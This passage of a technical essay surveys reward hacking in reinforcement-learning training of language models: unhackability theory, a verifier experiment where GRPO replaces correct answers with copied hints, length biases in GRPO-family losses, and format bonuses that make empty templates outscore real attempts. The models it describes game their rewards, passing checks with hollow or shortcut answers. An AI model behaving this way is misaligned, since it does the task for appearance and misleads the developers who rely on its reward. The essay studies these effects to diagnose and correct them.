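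In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If the robot can act at random, that proxy is hackable too. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to its owner, while a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher on the proxy, at 1, but is worth only 1.

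Their main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward is constant. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Language models meet the theorem's assumption of a finite environment because their vocabulary and output length are limited. The less favorable of its two cases applies to them, since a policy is a probability distribution that training can adjust by tiny amounts. In the kettle example, let a full answer without commas be worth 9, the four-word answer 2, and anything with a comma 0. A policy that writes the full answer 95% of the time and includes a comma the other 5% has an average value of 8.55 and an average verifier reward of 0.95. Always writing the four-word answer raises the reward to 1 but lowers the value to 2. Any verifier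 that gives the same pass to answers of different value can reward a worse policy more in this way, and adding more checks reduces the problem without eliminating it.

A hackable reward is not necessarily hacked in training. Skalse and colleagues stress that the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would ever move between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the resulting standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. For instruction following, the original model's response quality is an obvious threshold. The constraint-only runs of Yoon and colleagues count as hacking by that standard, since quality fell below its starting point in all five settings.

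Victoria Krakovna has collected real cases of specification gaming, in which a system meets only the letter of its objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) compares such a system to a student who copies a classmate's homework. The post that introduced the collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the post quotes a typical example, in which an agent trained in a learned simulation of a game found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs fizzle out.

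This is a catalogue rather than a theory, so it has no assumptions to test. It covers cases like answering "China" to a request for a chapter of alternate history, but not a gradual drop in response length from 250 tokens to 111, because each of the shorter answers was a legitimate attempt that the original model sometimes made. Searching the outputs for obvious tricks would miss that kind of loss.

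### A verifier that checks two digits out of twelve

It is hard to measure how much content a kettle guide has lost. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task where every answer is either right or wrong. The model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair, so the full answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one mistake, so a model that copies the hint always passes with a wrong answer.

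The team first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that fail. It then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds (320 responses in all) and repeated this with five random seeds.

| | Answers that pass | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Conditioned on a pass (calculated) | 100% | about 44% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |

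The middle row is 30.5 divided by 69.5. A policy that had only learned to pass would have become more accurate, because the failures would have disappeared and the correct answers would have kept their share of the passing answers. GRPO instead removed nearly all the correct answers, although the verifier never scored one below a copied hint. In this experiment, the policy could have increased its reward without losing them. Correctness also fell from 31.2% to 0.5% when training began from a second starting mixture.

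Moya and colleagues explain the growth of wrong answers with a model of training as a smooth flow along the gradient. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of correct answers and of wrong answers that pass, and $p$ their sum. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each, the log-odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$ change at the rate

$$\dot{z} = (1 - p)(p_H - p_G)$$

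The more common kind of passing answer pulls further ahead because it contributes more to the gradient. Copied hints were more common at the start, at 39.1% against 30.5% for correct answers. But following this equation until 99.4% of answers pass would still leave about 27% correct, so that initial gap explains only a small part of the collapse. In a real network, responses share parameters, and Moya and colleagues show that an update favouring correct answers over failures can also favour wrong passing answers over correct ones, which they call leakage. Copying plausibly spread more easily because the same habit works on every prompt, while a correct answer takes six separate replacements.

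They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the verifier's results alone. Two runs can have the same prompts, random choices and verifier, yet every passing answer is correct in one run while some are wrong in the other. The responses, rewards and updates are identical in both, so any test that uses only this record must give the same result for both. A KL penalty doesn't help, since it adds no information about which passing answers are correct. The proof doesn't apply to someone who knows what the task requires, which is why Lambert and colleagues and T-Tech's team could find their empty answers by reading them.

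The remedy adds a small amount of such knowledge by auditing passing answers to check whether they are actually correct. The method uses the audited answers to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes wrong passing answers more likely, removes the part that would change the overall pass rate, and subtracts the rest from each GRPO update. If the pass rate holds steady while wrong passing answers become rarer, correct ones must become more common.

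| Share of passing answers audited | Correct, with the pass-rate part removed | Correct, with the full direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| all | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| a quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

When a quarter of passing answers were audited, the method used an average of 72 labels per run. Removing the pass-rate part made learning faster but gave no advantage at the end. When every passing answer was audited, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with that part removed and 65.6% with it kept.

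The experiment is small and Moya and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves, so we can't infer much about ordinary training from the size of the collapse. Their theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The audits worked because software could label each answer as right or wrong without error. To audit kettle guides in the same way, a person or a judge model would have to decide which passing answers are too thin to count, and would get some of those decisions wrong.

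## How do the training formulas themselves change answer length?

GRPO gives two passing answers to the same prompt the same advantage, but the shorter one can gain more from the update because the loss averages over the tokens in each answer. Short answers also pass the verifier more often, but this effect would remain even if long answers passed just as often.

### Dividing by the length of a response

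Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO first adds up one term for each token $t$ of a rollout $i$:

$$S_i = \sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the rollout, and the clip function keeps that ratio within a narrow band. GRPO then divides each sum by the number of tokens in the rollout, $|y_i|$, and maximises the average over the $G$ rollouts in the group:

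$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|y_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|y_G|}\right)$$

At the start of an update every ratio is 1. Apart from the common factor $1/G$, each token then has a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$:

| Advantage | Each token of a 50-token answer | Each token of a 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| −1 | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The update reinforces the short answer four times as strongly per token as the long one when both pass, and penalizes the long answer only a quarter as much per token as the short one when both fail.

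The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the policy-gradient formula puts the full advantage $A$ on every token, however many there are. Dividing by length has the same effect as replacing $A$ with $A/|y|$, as if a 50-token pass counted four times as much as a 200-token pass, even though the weights in each answer add up to the same total, 1 or −1.

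### Pass rate and length

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, infer that a high pass rate makes answers shorter and a low one makes them longer. The obvious argument is that passes push towards brevity and failures push towards length, so whichever is more common wins. That argument is incomplete, because GRPO gives the rarer outcome larger advantages. With $k$ passes in a group of $G$, the advantages are

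$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

If six of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73, so the passes and the failures each total 3.46 in absolute value. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two totals are equal in size at any pass rate.

The conclusion still holds in a simple model. Suppose half of a policy's answers have 50 tokens and half have 200, both lengths pass with probability $p$, and training can adjust short passes, long passes, short failures and long failures separately. Passes then shift towards the short answers and failures towards the long ones, with equal force. But a given push changes a response's probability in proportion to how probable it already is, so it moves more probability on the side that is more common. One small update changes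 the overall share of short answers by an amount proportional to

$$(2p-1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is positive when more than half the answers pass and negative when fewer do. Without the division by length, it would be zero at every pass rate.

Experiments only partly fit this rule, because right and wrong answers differ in length to begin with. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on three sets of four competition problems. At the start, it solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of its attempts on the three sets, so the rule predicts that answers would first get longer. Instead, they got shorter as accuracy rose under both PPO and GRPO, probably because the distilled models' wrong answers on AIME 2024 were about twice as long as their right ones. Making right answers more common therefore shortens the average, with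 or without a bias in the loss.

The same team found the opposite trend when it used PPO to train a model on four problems that the model never solved. Every response scored −0.5, and the responses grew longer as the loss fell. PPO usually gives earlier tokens less credit for the final reward, and the average loss of a response with $T$ tokens is then roughly proportional to $-R/T$, where $R$ is the reward minus the predicted value. If $R$ is negative, a longer response has a smaller loss.

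### When every rollout passes

In GRPO, when all the rollouts in a group fail, or all pass, every score equals the group mean, so the advantages are zero and dividing by length has no effect.

Groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect are common. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both correct and incorrect answers.

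The policy can still change on such a group if training includes a KL penalty, which does not depend on the advantages. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the model quickly converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty than long ones. Four unsolvable problems are an extreme training set, and most real batches contain some prompts with mixed results, but the run shows that answers can become much shorter without any reward for brevity.

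### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified the bias while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that some of the growth could come from the smaller per-token penalty on long wrong answers.

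Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), a correction to GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the rollouts pass or nearly all fail. Its developers derived the update from the expected reward and found that neither division belongs in it.

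The Dr. GRPO paper tests the correction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answers lengthened under both methods as the reward rose. They kept lengthening under GRPO after the reward's growth slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO, where wrong answers were also substantially shorter. The paper plots these lengths without giving exact numbers. Its main reported accuracy, 43.3% on AIME 2024, comes from a separate 7B model trained with Dr. GRPO, so it does not measure the correction's effect.

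Some PPO code has the same problem as GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training text has the same fixed length and the division is harmless.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier.

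### Averaging over all the tokens in a group

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by the group's total token count:

$$\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{|y_1|+\dots+|y_G|}$$

Every token in the group now has the same weight, apart from its advantage. In a group with one 50-token answer and one 200-token answer, the rules divide the weight as follows:

| Rule | Divides by | Weight per token, short against long | Share of the total weight, short and long |
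|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | each answer's own length | 4 to 1 | 50% and 50% |
| DAPO | total tokens in the group | 1 to 1 | 20% and 80% |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant | 1 to 1 | 20% and 80% |

The last column shows why practical advice conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, objects that token-level averaging gives long responses more influence on the update, and recommends averaging within each response first. Liu, Chen and colleagues remove that step. When response lengths differ, no rule can weight all tokens equally and also weight all responses equally. The policy-gradient formula supports equal weight for tokens.

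Token-level averaging has its own side effect, which Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling. If the failing answers in a group are on average four times as long as the passing ones, they have four times as much total weight, and the update mostly suppresses failures. GRPO's rule keeps the total weight of passing and failing answers balanced.

Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on two sets of maths problems, changing only the averaging rule and keeping DAPO's other settings. They compared token-level averaging, GRPO's rule and their own compromise, which averages over tokens separately within the passing and failing answers. None of the three was best throughout. In mean accuracy over six benchmarks, token-level averaging reached a higher peak than GRPO's rule in three of the four comparisons, but GRPO's rule was higher at the final step in three of the four. On one training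 set, Qwen3-1.7B finished at 43.6% with token-level averaging, 44.8% with GRPO's rule and 47.0% with the compromise.

The choice of rule probably matters more for models whose answers vary widely in length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared GRPO's rule with DAPO's on two small models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training with GRPO's rule was unstable, and wrong answers ran much longer than right ones. On a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, training was stable under both rules. Relative to average length, the Qwen model's answers to the same prompt varied more than twice as much as the distilled model's.

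### A stronger bias in GSPO

GSPO, or group sequence policy optimisation, is a later variant meant to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. In place of a separate probability ratio for each token, it uses one ratio for the whole response. Let $r_i$ be the response's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. GSPO then takes a root of $r_i$ that depends on the response's length:

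$$s_i = r_i^{1/|y_i|}$$

The exponent brings the division by length back into the gradient, so it biases the token weights in the same way GRPO does.

Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because passes and failures roughly balance, but a much larger effect in GSPO, because its clipping upsets that balance. GSPO drops a whole response from the update when the response's ratio leaves the allowed range. Developers often allow larger increases in probability than decreases, so training drops more failures than passes. The remaining passes then dominate the update and favour short answers.

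Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. They compared it with GSPO on two text models:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 68.0% | 80.0% |

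Accuracy is an average over four maths benchmarks for the first model and two for the second. The reward was the same under both methods, so the differences in length come from the loss. The extra accuracy may come from longer reasoning, but rescaling each response's loss term also changes the size of the updates, and the comparison does not separate these two explanations.

The evidence for a small effect in GRPO is weaker, because the team did not train a GRPO model without the division. They compared GRPO with GSPO on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 44.0% and 43.6%, while LUSPO reached 45.6%. A small effect on GRPO's average answer length also fits the earlier finding on wrong answers, since right answers can get shorter while wrong ones get longer.

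The training data also affected length. With GSPO, the vision-language model's answers became much shorter when it trained on one dataset of visual questions, but grew longer when the team added harder maths problems.

### How much does the division explain?

Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu, Chen and colleagues consider only the denominator. A longer response also has more terms in the sum in the numerator, so its average does not necessarily shrink. The objection is correct about the size of the loss, but it does not change the per-token weights.

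Fatemi and colleagues' more useful argument concerns the token that ends a response. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to stop where the response stopped, and a negative one makes it less likely, so failures encourage longer answers even if nobody divides by length. Their analysis agrees with Liu, Chen and colleagues that when two passing answers differ in length, GRPO generally reinforces the opening of the shorter one more strongly. The two teams disagree more about the mechanism than about the direction of the effect. If Fatemi and colleagues are right, removing the division by length will leave some of the effect in place.

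Mu and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained a 1.5B distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on maths, updating it only on passes in one run and only on failures in another, then repeated both runs with the length bias removed. To see how far each model relied on long answers, they reduced the output limit from 32,768 tokens to 8,192 and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
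|---|---|---|
| GRPO, failures only | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| GRPO, passes only | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Bias removed, failures only | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Bias removed, passes only | 3.70 | 2.56 |

Training on failures left the model more dependent on long outputs in both versions. The correction narrowed the gap between training on failures and training on passes from 1.51 points to 1.20 on AIME and from 2.35 to 1.68 on AMC, changes small enough to be noise. The table includes no token counts, and a loss of accuracy under a token limit measures length only indirectly.

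In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) measured answer length while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on an arithmetic puzzle, either with GRPO or with repeated supervised training on the model's own answers. When the supervised training used only right answers, length stayed roughly constant. When it also made wrong answers less likely, the model's wrong answers became much longer and its right ones only slightly longer. The same happened under GRPO. This result links the growth in length to training on wrong answers, which fits both the division by length and the argument about the ending token.

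Batch size can also affect whether answers grow or shrink. Nohara and colleagues first generated answers to 512 prompts at a time but updated the policy on 32 at a time, so the later updates in each round used answers from an outdated policy. Answers became shorter and scores on two maths benchmarks fell. When the team generated answers to 64 prompts at a time and updated on all 64 together, answers grew longer and scores held steady.

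### Do these corrections help with constraint rewards?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, where a longer answer usually means more reasoning. The closest evidence of lost content comes from *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a report on a model that finds objects in crowded images. It argues that short rollouts are more likely to have a positive advantage early in training, and that GRPO's division by length then pushes the model to list fewer objects. The model's training therefore replaces that division with Dr. GRPO's constant.

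When rewards check constraints, it is hard to predict whether dividing by answer length will favour longer or shorter answers. The models in Yoon and colleagues' study passed only about 27% of the IFBench prompts before training. If they passed similarly few of the training prompts, the division would have favoured longer answers at first. Long answers also fail more often, and the division reduces the penalty on each of their tokens, so removing it could shorten answers faster early in the run. Once most rollouts pass, the division favours short answers, and removing it could slow the shortening.

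No published study appears to have trained a model on constraint rewards with and without any of these corrections, so it is unknown how much of the shortening comes from the loss formula. A direct test would require training the same starting model twice on constraint rewards alone, once with the division and once without, and comparing the quality and length of the responses.

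## When does a bonus for format change what the model learns?

Developers often add small terms to the main reward, such as a bonus for using the right tags or a penalty for a long answer. They usually do this because a model that rarely solves a problem learns little from a reward for correct answers alone. Some kinds of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a bonus for completing the format has no such guarantee. On hard problems, it can give an empty answer a higher reward than a real attempt.

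### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are harmless. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward is worth one step later compared with now. The theorem says that the best policies with this addition are exactly the best policies without it, whatever potentials the designer picks. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

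The reason is that the terms cancel along an episode. Over $T$ steps they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent cannot change because it depends only on the starting state.

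In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. If the reward had been the change in a potential based on distance to the goal, with no discounting, riding ten metres closer would have earned ten points and riding ten metres back would have lost them, so a full circle would have earned nothing.

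In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each new token leads to a new state, and $\gamma$ is normally 1. Suppose a developer assigns a potential of 0.2 to any unfinished response that has opened its thinking tags correctly, and 0 to every other state. The policy gains 0.2 when it opens the tags and loses 0.2 when the response ends, so the two cancel. A bonus of 0.2 for the finished format is never subtracted, so two responses with equally good content can differ in total reward.

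Potential-based shaping is safe, but it has no effect in standard GRPO. GRPO scores only the whole response, and the potentials add the same total to every rollout for a prompt, so subtracting the group's mean removes them. They can help only in methods that credit individual steps, such as PPO with its value network. The theorem therefore does not cover any format bonus that has an effect in standard GRPO.

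A format bonus does not change which policy is best if the model can always answer correctly in the right format, because that policy earns both rewards in full. The bonus can cause harm on problems that the model cannot reliably solve.

### A real attempt against an empty template

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the right format earns another 0.2. On a hard problem, a real attempt is correct 5% of the time and follows the format 70% of the time, since long reasoning gives the model more chances to omit a tag or reach the length limit. It earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.19 on average. An empty template, with nothing between the thinking tags and an arbitrary number in the answer box, is never correct but always follows the format, so it earns 0.20, slightly more than the real attempt.

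If $p$ is the chance that an attempt is correct, $f$ the chance that it keeps the format and $b$ the bonus, the template pays better when

$$b > \frac{p}{1-f}$$

In the example that is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The threshold varies a great deal from problem to problem:

| Attempts that are correct | Attempts that keep the format | Bonus above which the template pays better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 0.03 |
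| 5% | 70% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 99% | 5.00 |

No single format bonus is safe for a training set that mixes easy and hard problems. With the equal weights that DeepSeek used for R1, a real attempt earns more reward than a correctly formatted non-attempt only if it is correct more often than it breaks the format. A model that already keeps the format almost every time meets that condition easily, which is a good reason to teach the format with supervised examples before reinforcement training.

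### Why a smaller bonus may not help

The table compares average rewards, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which can make a tiny bonus as strong as a large one. Suppose half the policy's responses to the hard problem are real attempts and half are empty templates. A group of eight responses then has no correct answer 82% of the time, and in those groups the rewards differ only because of the format bonus. If seven responses follow the format and one doesn't, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. These advantages are the same for a bonus of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.01, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the bonus.

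Only real attempts break the format in this example, so groups without a correct answer push the policy towards the template. Groups with a correct answer push the other way, but they are rarer and don't offset this, so even a bonus of 0.01 makes the template more common when averaged over many groups. The threshold of 0.17 would still hold for Dr. GRPO because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

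The bonus pushes the policy towards the template only while its attempts keep breaking the format. If the policy learns to format its attempts correctly before it produces only the template, the template loses its advantage. Otherwise, the policy stops sampling attempts and can no longer improve them.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse the same conflict through the gradient. In their general reward, a correct answer, which always counts as correctly formatted, earns $\alpha$, a wrong answer in the right format earns $\beta$, and anything else earns $\delta$. The update to the model's reasoning then has two parts. The first favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, with strength $(\alpha-\beta)P_{\text{correct}}$, and the second favours reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, right or wrong, with strength $(\beta-\delta)P_{\text{format}}$.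 $P_{\text{correct}}$ and $P_{\text{format}}$ are how often the current policy produces correct and well-formatted answers.

For the real attempts in the example, the pull towards correctness is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 and the pull towards format is 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, nearly three times as strong. Zhou, Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy tends to hack the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format. They also reject the common fix of giving a negative score to a wrong answer in the right format, because only the differences between the three scores matter. Scores of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.3 have the same effect as 1.2, 0.2 and 0.

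Their own correction divides each part of the reward by how often the policy already earns it:

$$\frac{\alpha-\beta}{P_{\text{correct}}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]+\frac{\beta-\delta}{P_{\text{format}}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{format}]$$

In the example, a correct answer now earns 1/0.05 + 0.2/0.70, or about 20.3, while a wrong answer in the right format earns about 0.3. The two pulls become 1 and 0.2, which is the balance the developer asked for. In practice, the training algorithm has to estimate both rates from the rollouts. If a problem has a 5% success rate, eight attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time. When that happens, the correctness term is zero for every rollout and only the format term remains. The paper's main experiments use a different training method, so they do not measure how well this reward works.

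### Learning the format first

A format reward can also improve accuracy a lot early in training. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on maths problems without checking whether the answers were right. In one version, the reward was 1 if SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted the form of the answer, and 0 if not. For roughly the first 15 steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose as fast as in a run that rewarded correct answers, and those steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run barely improved in 100 steps.

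The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (further trained on maths) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 |

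DeepSeek-Math cannot have learned mathematics from a check on format. It presumably could solve these problems already but wrote its answers in a format the grader could not parse, or kept writing after reaching them. Xin and colleagues take the results as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. This interpretation fits the Qwen models better than Llama and Mathstral, for which the format reward produced only about 60% and 45%, respectively, of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

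Any valid number in a box would have earned the full reward, yet these policies did not learn to write boxed answers without substance. This is probably because the reward saturated, since it stops changing the policy once every rollout for a prompt has the right format. A format reward does the most damage when many responses still fail the format check and those with less substance fail it less often.

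### What happens when models can skip the reasoning

The usual format reward for reasoning models requires a thinking block followed by an answer block. *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser reward that accepted any alternation of the two, or an answer block alone. The researchers trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on maths, code and logic tasks, using three policy-gradient methods. By the end of every run, the model wrote only the answer. Final accuracy was lower than with the strict format in 21 of 24 comparisons. On grade-school maths, Gemma-3 12B scored 86.4% with the looser reward and 94.6% with the strict one.

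They then rewarded three nested formats equally: a boxed answer, a boxed answer inside answer tags, and the full structure with a thinking block. A response in the full structure satisfied all three and earned the most, but the policies learned the plain box first, within 200 to 300 steps. According to the paper's introduction, the policy in this equal-reward run never learned the hardest format, but according to the results section, it learned that format last. When the full structure was worth four times as much as the box, the policies still learned the box first, though use of the two harder formats then rose at the same time. When a response could count towards only one of the three formats, every run settled on the plain box and stayed there.

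Sanyal and colleagues explain all this as a built-in preference for simplicity, but sampling is a less mysterious explanation. In the analysis by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, training pushes the policy towards a format in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. Models produce a plain box often and a perfect sequence of tags rarely, so the box gets reinforced first. If the formats exclude each other, the rare ones soon disappear from the samples, and the size of their reward no longer matters.

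The KL penalty changed the result here only at strengths well above the usual ones. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy learned the shortcut, while at 0.3 it stayed closer to the original model and received less reward.

A strict format does not guarantee that the tags contain any reasoning. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes two behaviors that earlier researchers had noticed in models trained on multiple-choice medical questions. In the first, the thinking block only states the answer. Asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes, the model wrote between the thinking tags that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops, then chose that option. In the second, the model reasons step by step, but before the thinking tags open. A reader can still see the explanation, but software that separates the reasoning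 from the answer would misplace it.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty from the reward for each habit. To catch announced answers, a program converts the thinking block into a vector and measures its similarity to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the response loses points in proportion. A fixed penalty applies when too many words come before the thinking tags. They report less reward hacking and good accuracy. However, similarity to a stock phrase is an indirect sign of missing reasoning, so the program may penalize a careful argument that closes with "the correct answer is" and miss a bare answer in unusual wording.

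### Several rewards at once

Many training runs now combine three or four rewards, and the usual practice is to add them up and let GRPO normalise the sum. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this changes the weights the developer chose. The real influence of reward $j$ on the update is

$$\frac{\lambda_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}$$

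where $\lambda_j$ is the chosen weight, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that reward within the group, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the sum. A reward counts for more when the rollouts differ more on it. Suppose one rollout in eight is correct and four have the right format, and the two rewards have equal weight. The standard deviations are 0.33 for correctness and 0.50 for format, so format counts one and a half times as much. Early in training this favours easy terms, because about half the rollouts may pass them while hardly any pass the hard ones.

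Girgis and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world to reach a goal while avoiding lava tiles. When they summed the rewards, a weight of just 0.01 on the lava penalty was enough to reduce lava visits almost to their minimum. When they normalised each reward separately and then added the results, the agent's behaviour changed gradually with the weight.

Separate normalisation also makes the size of a format bonus matter again. In the earlier example of half attempts and half templates, the template now gains only if the bonus exceeds about 0.19, close to the threshold for average rewards.

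Normalising each reward separately does not stop a policy from trading a hard goal for an easy one. Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths with rewards for correctness, format, giving a whole number as the answer, and brevity. GDPO, another recent variant of GRPO, normalises each reward separately but keeps the weights fixed. Constrained GRPO also normalises them separately, but it treats brevity as the goal and the other three as requirements. For the 7B model, at least 95% of answers had to be correct and at least 99% had to meet each of the other two requirements. Training raises the weight on a requirement when the policy misses its target and lowers the weight when the policy exceeds it.

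| Method (7B model) | Correct | Right format | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.768 | 0.990 | 127 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, rewards summed first | 0.731 | 0.988 | 120 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.887 | 0.989 | 257 tokens |
| PPO with the same kind of adjustable weights | 0.891 | 0.980 | 328 tokens |

All four policies kept the format at least 98% of the time, so a format score would not have revealed the difference between them. GDPO's answers were half as long as constrained GRPO's, and about 12 percentage points fewer were correct. Both methods normalise the rewards separately, so the adjustable weights probably explain the gap. The weights were not enough by themselves, because the version that summed the rewards before normalising did worst. The accuracy gap between GDPO and constrained GRPO was narrower for the two smaller models, at 8 points for 1.5B and 3 points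 for 3B.

If a target is beyond the model's ability, the weight on that target keeps rising at the expense of everything else, so the team required the 1.5B model to get only 75% of answers right. The 7B model met its 95% target on the training problems but not on the test.

Total reward is a poor measure of this kind of trade-off. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same maths problems in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, and the model with the highest reward was not the most accurate.

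### Penalties and targets for length

A penalty on every token rewards a short answer for getting even shorter. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, ran into this when they tried to hold a model to an average budget of $B$ tokens. Their starting point was to subtract

$$\lambda\,\frac{L-B}{B}$$

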